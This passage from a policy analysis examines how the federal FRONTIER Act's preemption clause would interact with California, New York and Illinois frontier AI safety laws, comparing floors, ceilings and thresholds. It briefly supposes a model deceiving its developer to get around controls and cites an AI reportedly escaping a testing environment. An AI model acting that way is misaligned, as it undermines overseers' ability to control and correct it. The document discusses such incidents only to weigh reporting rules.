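The first clause should preserve most negligence and product liability claims, because those duties apply to every manufacturer. The June draft was clearer because it named common-law remedies. Without those words, a developer could argue that a jury verdict about a missing warning is an "other requirement" to disclose catastrophic risks. The argument would probably fail, because negligence law doesn't target AI developers, but Congress could easily rule it out.

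Under the second clause, a state may regulate deployers only if it doesn't impose substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". For example, California could forbid hospitals from using an untested diagnostic model, but it would risk losing the clause's protection if it required the developer to do the testing.

That condition doesn't preempt anything by itself. Section 9 displaces a state duty on developers only if the duty falls within one of the three subjects, so a testing rule about ordinary medical errors should survive even without the savings clause. Developers could still cite the condition as a sign that Congress wanted to keep the states out of model development altogether.

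The third clause has no such condition. A state could apparently require a developer to change how it trains a chatbot if the purpose was to protect children from content that promotes self-harm. States may therefore find it safer to write AI laws about children than about the public as a whole.

### Proposals for a federal floor

Many safety and consumer groups want Congress to set minimum requirements and let states go further. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for a "strong floor". They also wanted the government to set the safety standards and require independent audits.

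Two House proposals followed on 19 November. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the wording.

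A federal floor requires a way to tell whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. This is easy for reporting deadlines, since 24 hours is stricter than 72. But suppose federal law let developers redact security details from audit reports, and a state required them to publish everything. The state rule would tell the public more about a developer's safety work, but the published details could also help someone steal the model. People who care about safety could reasonably disagree about which rule protects the public better.

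If the statute didn't name anyone to decide whether it preempts a state law, courts would decide when a developer sued. The state could enforce its law in the meantime unless a judge blocked it. Congress could instead give the decision to a federal agency, as it has in other fields. Under a 1999 financial privacy law, for example, a federal agency determines whether a state's rules give consumers greater protection.

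Truck safety law shows how a federal official's power to override state rules can turn a federal floor into something close to a ceiling. States may have stricter rules than the federal ones, but the Secretary of Transportation can set them aside if they have no safety benefit or unreasonably burden interstate commerce. In 2018 the department used this power against California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 2021. An Under Secretary with similar power over AI laws could strike down the stricter state rules that the floor was supposed to allow.

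States that want federal law to set only a minimum standard should therefore ask Congress to leave the question to the courts and put the burden of proof on the developer. Developers would object that judges in different states might rule differently, which would bring back the patchwork of state rules. That drawback is hard to avoid if states are to have any power to exceed the federal standard.

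### Prospects after the midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 left little time to pass any of these bills. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then dies. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act under a new number, and new members and committee leaders could change its terms.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a preemption law will normally need support from both parties. That helps explain why sponsors moved from a moratorium alone to bills with safety duties. It also makes whether federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling for state law the hardest part of the negotiation. Obernolte wants uniform rules, but a floor would let states add their own requirements. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, who also come from both parties, want states to keep that power.

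## How each kind of preemption changes safety obligations

Congress can leave AI developers' safety duties to the states, or suspend state law without replacing it. If Congress writes federal duties, they can be a ceiling on state requirements, a floor under them, or a separate track that each developer may join. The table compares what these five regimes would require in 2028 of a developer above every revenue and spending threshold.

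The federal duties in the table come from the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. The ceiling column assumes that section 9, the bill's preemption clause, displaces the acts in California, New York and Illinois, as the sponsors intended. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a floor instead of a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

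| | State law alone | Moratorium, no federal duties | Federal ceiling | Federal floor | Optional federal track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, in three states | No | Yes, with federal minimum contents | Federal duty, plus stricter state ones | Federal or state version |
| Outside audit | Yearly in Illinois | No | Yearly, plus continuing assessment | Federal duty, plus stricter state ones | Federal or state version |
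| Incident reports | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | No | 72 hours, to the Commerce Department | Federal duty, plus stricter state ones | Federal or state version |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None in the three acts | No | Yes, for the Commerce Secretary | Yes, and states could add their own | Only over firms that join, unless Congress covers all |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million to $3 million per violation | None | $1 million a day | Federal and state penalties | Depends on the track |
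| Private suits | Ordinary claims, such as negligence | Ordinary claims, if general laws are exempt | Ordinary claims, probably | Ordinary claims, plus any new state right to sue | Ordinary claims, unless joining brings immunity |

A moratorium gives the public the least protection. A developer could still publish a safety framework, but no state could penalise it for abandoning the framework. People harmed by a model could usually still sue, since the moratorium the House passed in 2025 exempted most general laws. But a lawsuit after a disaster comes too late for the victims, and the damages could be far more than the developer can pay.

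For the largest developers, the federal ceiling would be stricter than current state law in several ways. Suppose a developer's framework promises a weekly test for signs of deception, and the developer skips it for 30 days. California could seek up to $1 million if a court treated the lapse as one violation, while the federal government could seek up to $30 million. The ceiling would also create a power to stop a dangerous model, which none of the three states has done.

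A floor would keep the federal duties and let states add to them, but it would also create more paperwork and more arguments over which state duties really add protection. HB 286, a failed Utah bill, gives examples of duties that might be disputed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), its main provisions would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Large developers with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued.

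Under a federal floor, Utah's 15-day deadline would add little to a 72-hour federal one, but its right to sue for whistleblowers would provide protection that the July bill lacks. Under the July bill's ceiling, Utah could no longer require the safety plan or the incident reports. It could still require the child protection plan because section 9 exempts laws protecting minors.

### Buzbee on floors and ceilings

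The law professor William Buzbee argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that federal floors and ceilings work very differently. A floor leaves state regulators and juries free to demand more. A ceiling that comes with federal duties fixes both the least and the most that government may require, which Buzbee calls "unitary federal choice". He warns that relying on one decision in this way can produce poorly suited rules and encourage interest groups to distort them.

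Suppose experience shows that 72 hours is too long to wait for a report of stolen model weights, because thieves can copy them within a day. If federal law set a floor, New York could require a report within 12 hours, but if it set a ceiling, any shorter deadline would have to wait for Congress.

However, states can't relax a federal floor that is too strict, even if the 72-hour deadline made engineers write reports when they should be containing the damage. A floor also lets one state impose a costly rule on a product sold everywhere. Buzbee's argument is therefore most persuasive where too little protection would be much worse than too much, which is easier to believe of a model that could help kill thousands of people than of software that ranks job applicants.

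### Two firms on opposite sides of the thresholds

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Alder had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $800 million on AI development over the past 36 months. Birch had $200 million in revenue last year and has spent $3 billion on AI development over the same 36 months.

In California, Alder is a large developer because its revenue exceeded $500 million last year, and Birch isn't. The FRONTIER Act reverses this result because both companies pass its revenue test of $50 million over 36 months, but only Birch has spent the required $1 billion on AI development. Birch is still well short of the top tier, so it wouldn't need an independent verification organisation (IVO).

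| Duty | Alder, SB 53 | Alder, FRONTIER Act | Birch, SB 53 | Birch, FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Report with each new model | Detailed | Basic in practice | Basic | Detailed |
| Regular reports on risks from internal use | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
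| Main civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million a day | None | Up to $1 million a day |

The bill calls for developers to publish risk assessments conducted under their frameworks. Alder would have no federal duty to write a framework, so it might have no such assessments to publish, and its federal report on a new model would be basic.

The choice of regime decides whether each company must have a safety framework at all.

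| Regime | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| State law alone | Yes | No |
| Moratorium | No | No |
| Federal ceiling | No | Yes |
| Federal floor | Yes, under state law | Yes, under federal law |
| Optional federal track with the same thresholds | No, if it joins | No, if it stays out |

The optional track does as badly as the moratorium in this example. Alder would join to escape California's framework duty and Birch would stay out to avoid the federal one, both legally. Congress could prevent this by requiring a framework from every developer that joins, whatever its size. SB 53 has a safer option, because California decides which federal reporting standards are good enough to replace its own.

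Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call in June that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The ceiling would fail that test for Alder on frameworks but pass it on incident reports, because Alder would have to report sooner and would face larger penalties. It would pass on both for Birch.

### Incentives near the thresholds

Alder would have to lose $100 million in annual revenue to escape California's framework duty, far more than the framework would cost. A company on track for $502 million in revenue could escape more easily. If it delayed a $3 million order from December to January, it would finish the year at $499 million and avoid large-developer status for the next year.

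The federal test gives companies more room to plan around it because it depends on spending. The U.S. House text counts money "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. It counts the money whether a company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years, so companies can't use that accounting choice to lower the total. But a company still has to decide how much of a shared cost to attribute to development.

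Suppose a developer spends $1.4 billion on computing over 36 months and uses the same chips to train models and to serve customers. If it attributes 72% of the cost to training, it has spent $1.008 billion on development and counts as a large developer. If it attributes 70%, it has spent $980 million and does not. Engineers could honestly differ by two percentage points, particularly when the company also trains models on the answers it generates for customers.

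Counting security and evaluation costs toward the spending total discourages developers from doing that work. A company at $990 million could become a large developer by spending another $15 million on protecting its weights and testing for dangerous abilities. Congress could leave safety work out of the total, but developers would then have a reason to describe training as evaluation. Excluding safety spending only up to a fixed amount would limit that problem.

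The bill applies its spending test on the first day of each month, using a rolling 36-month period. Alder could schedule a $300 million training run for when $150 million of older spending drops out, which would leave its total at $950 million, below the $1 billion threshold. A company could also cross the threshold briefly without having to publish anything. If it first qualified on 1 March, its framework would be due on 30 May, but if its total fell below $1 billion on 1 May, it could argue that the duty had lapsed. Spending at successful developers tends to grow too quickly for these tactics to work for long.

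Ownership can change both results. If a parent company with $5 billion in annual revenue bought Birch, California would count that revenue and treat Birch as a large developer. Under the federal bill, a parent could help Birch avoid coverage by owning it directly and paying $2.4 billion of Birch's $3 billion in development costs. The bill's definition of an affiliate leaves out direct control, so Birch could argue that only its own $600 million counts. If the parent owned Birch through a holding company, the full $3 billion would clearly count.

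Spending by an outside investor is harder to cover. A cloud company with a 30% stake in Birch but no control over it could pay $2.2 billion of Birch's computing bills in its own name, leaving Birch's spending at $800 million. To cover such deals, the bill would have to count computing that others pay for on a developer's behalf.

### Losing state duties before federal ones begin

If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, section 9 would apply at once, but the Commerce Department would have until 28 December to set up its incident reporting system. Large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish frameworks and hire their first auditors.

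Suppose a developer discovers in September 2027 that its model has been deceiving it to get around controls. New York and Illinois would normally each require a report within 72 hours. If section 9 had displaced their acts, the developer would not have to file either report, and the federal system for receiving its report might not exist. The separate duty to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours could still apply, but only if the incident put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

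Most developers probably already have safety frameworks and wouldn't abandon them during a six-month or one-year wait, but the laws exist for any developer that would. The wait could also be longer than planned, because federal agencies often miss deadlines. The Commerce Department was already late with its list of "onerous" state AI laws in 2026. The bill doesn't restore state law if the new reporting system is late.

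Congress could prevent a gap between state and federal duties by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins. A federal floor would also avoid most of the gap, because the state duties would continue.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to match the thresholds to the developers that present catastrophic risk, but it allows the thresholds only to be raised. A review at least every two years would cover only whether to raise them, even if the evidence supported lowering them.

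Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train in 2027 would take 8 × 10^25 in 2028, below the threshold. Companies that had already trained a frontier model would still be frontier developers, but a new competitor with an equally dangerous model would have no federal duties. Under the ceiling, states couldn't require a safety framework from it either.

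Raising the spending threshold could have a similar effect. If the Under Secretary raised it from $1 billion to $4 billion, Birch would no longer need a framework or an audit. If federal law set only a floor, California could respond by extending SB 53 to Birch.

Letting the thresholds move only upwards stops an agency from extending its own power to thousands of start-ups and leaves that decision to elected members of Congress. The drawback is that Congress can be slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold after a public hearing, while keeping the revenue and spending tests to protect small companies.

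### Who counts as a developer

The FRONTIER Act imposes duties on a "frontier developer", while section 9 protects a much wider group, any "artificial intelligence developer" that isn't solely a deployer.

Suppose a medical software company downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with very little compute. It could tell federal officials that it isn't a frontier developer, because it did almost none of the training. It could also tell a state that it is an AI developer, because it built and owns the modified model. Blackstone took a similar approach under tax and securities law.

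If the modified model escaped the medical company's control, the original developer could argue that it has to report incidents only for its own models and that this one belongs to someone else. The medical company could deny being a frontier developer. Both arguments would be plausible, although under the bill the original training counts toward whether a modified model is a frontier model. Congress could end the dispute by requiring whoever controls the modified weights to report the incident.

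The wording on incident reports makes the wider definition more valuable. Section 9's rules on disclosure and audits concern catastrophic risk, but its reporting rule also covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The medical company could cite those words against a state law that required it to report patient injuries. The state would answer that the heading refers to "frontier AI" and that a savings clause protects laws on how companies use AI. The state's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the company's argument would be strong enough to delay enforcement.

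### A single federal office

The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer but sets no deadline. Any penalty would then depend on a federal or state attorney general going to court.

A second enforcer can remove a developer's financial incentive to break its safety commitments. Suppose a company would save $5 million by skipping tests it promised in its framework, and a 100-day violation could cost it $100 million. If federal officials have a 3% chance of winning that penalty, the expected cost is $3 million, which is less than the company would save. If a state has a separate 4% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6.9%. The expected cost rises to about $6.9 million, so running the tests becomes the less expensive choice.

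The FRONTIER Act partly provides a second enforcer by letting states sue under the federal rules. This would help most when federal lawyers took no action. It would help less if an administration friendly to the defendant took over a state's case and settled it on lenient terms. Only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order.

The office could also keep the bill's most demanding duty from taking effect by doing nothing. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for new clients. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for the first licence. If the office licensed nobody, no developer would have to get an assessment, and section 9 would still stop states from requiring their own. A yearly report to Congress on the supply of IVOs would reveal the delay but not end it. Congress could suspend section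 9's ban on state assessment requirements until an IVO is available.

### The case for one national rule

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" and prevent a patchwork of state rules. In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that the federal budget would be roughly $600 billion better off by the end of 2035 if Congress preempted the states' AI laws. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

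The estimate is weak evidence of what safety frameworks or incident reports cost. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only California had enacted a frontier safety act when the estimate appeared, so most of those laws concern other subjects. The FRONTIER Act would leave many of them in force. CCIA also counted 1,134 bills introduced that year, which indicates how much legislation companies have to monitor rather than comply with.

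CCIA's complaint about fragmentation is more convincing for laws that require different versions of a product than for the three frontier acts, which are so similar that a developer can use much the same framework for all of them. If ten more states copied the acts but each required its own annual audit at $2 million, a developer would pay $20 million a year for ten reports on the same safety practices. Congress could avoid most of that waste by requiring every state to accept one qualified audit, while letting states set stricter rules on other matters.

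Expertise is a better reason for federal involvement. An official judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may need classified information that a state office can't easily get. When the June draft appeared, Trahan's office argued that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". But the federal office that would do most of this work doesn't exist yet. A state could also rely on federal findings without giving up its own power to sue.

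A state that hosts an AI developer may regulate too little, because it gets much of the tax revenue and many of the jobs, while the victims of a catastrophic accident could live anywhere. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. She argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

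This is a strong argument for national duties, but a floor would provide those too. To justify a ceiling, its supporters also need to show that states will regulate too much. Their case is plausible when a state controls what happens before release. If Illinois made developers wait six months to release a model, patients in Ohio might lose access to a useful medical tool, though they couldn't vote in Illinois. A duty to send Illinois an incident report would barely affect people in Ohio. The case for a ceiling is stronger for testing and release rules than for reports. Yet section 9 clearly covers reports and may not cover a ban on releasing dangerous models.

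### The case for state authority

Speed is the states' clearest advantage. California, New York and Illinois enacted their safety acts within ten months of each other, while Congress has not yet passed one. The privacy group EPIC has long favoured federal privacy laws that set a floor, so that states can respond to new technology. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling.

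Acting quickly also leads to mistakes, but a state's mistakes are easier to reverse than federal ones and don't bind the other forty-nine states. Colorado, for example, replaced its 2024 act.

States can also try different rules. By 2029, officials could compare how often developers report problems under each law and whether Illinois's auditors find failures that companies missed. A federal ceiling in 2027 would end the comparison before Illinois's first audit.

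If states try different AI laws, they could learn which rules produce honest reports and useful audits, and Congress would need that information to write a good national law. Supporters of a national rule can correctly object that these experiments won't show which law prevents catastrophes, since catastrophes are rare and a model released in one state is usually available in all of them.

Some state Republicans also want to keep this power. Republican Doug Fiefia sponsored Utah's HB 286, which passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then told a state Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, signed a letter opposing that month's draft. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast reported. That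 fear is reasonable given Kalshi's lawsuits and the ambiguity of "new" in section 9, though the July bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft.

A week after the letter, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. So a Republican can oppose the White House on AI regulation and still win, though voters may have chosen Fiefia for other reasons.

Supporters of state authority should take seriously the risk that companies will accept federal audits and emergency powers only in exchange for a ceiling. If insisting on a floor stopped the bill, Birch would still have no framework duty and nobody would have a specific power to stop a dangerous model. According to Capitol Releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge has supported the FRONTIER Act, so not every industry watchdog opposes it. Still, a narrow ceiling that starts only when federal duties do would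 be a much better bargain than the July text.

### What the laboratories have asked for

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google responded to a White House request for ideas with different proposals. OpenAI suggested that companies could work voluntarily with the federal government and, in return, get relief from state rules on frontier model security, which is close to an optional federal track. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models.

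Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard. That September the company endorsed SB 53 but said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Its position was therefore closest to letting states regulate until Congress acts.

These statements came before the FRONTIER Act, so they don't show whether the companies would accept its audits, its emergency powers or a floor. They also reflect commercial interests. All three companies already had safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one would burden them less than it would a newer competitor. OpenAI's proposal would have let companies choose the regime that suited them better, as Alder and Birch do in the example.

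Supporters of preemption may still oppose the federal duties that come with it. The Washington Examiner reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft. In July, Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organisations, and CCIA was not among them.

### How far the banking evidence transfers

The studies of the Comptroller's 2004 preemption rule are most relevant to a moratorium, and to a company like Alder under a ceiling. The rule exempted national banks from state mortgage laws without comparable federal limits to replace them, and the banks' lending became riskier. An AI developer freed from a safety duty might also take more risk, especially if it is racing a competitor.

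Preemption could have a smaller effect on AI than it had on mortgages, because the state mortgage laws restricted risky loans, while the frontier acts mostly require companies to describe and follow their own safety plans. The effect would also be harder to measure, because researchers could compare loans and house prices across many counties but can't compare rates of AI catastrophe. Incident reports are the nearest substitute, and a moratorium would remove the duty to file them.

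The finding that state bank examiners gave softer ratings than federal ones lends some support to Obernolte's preference for federal standards. State officials may be reluctant to punish an important local employer, and California has more to lose than most states if AI developers leave. But a state bank has one state supervisor, while an AI developer answers to every state whose law covers its sales. A lenient attorney general in California couldn't excuse a developer from reporting to New York. The banking evidence is therefore a better argument for having several enforcers than for removing the states.

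Countrywide's move to a more lenient federal supervisor shows the risk of optional tracks. A federal office that developers could leave might relax its standards to keep them, particularly if it depended on their fees. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling avoids that problem because developers couldn't switch regulators, but they could still choose their auditors and, if large enough, their IVOs. To reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient, Congress could have the Under Secretary assign them to developers and pay them from a common fund.
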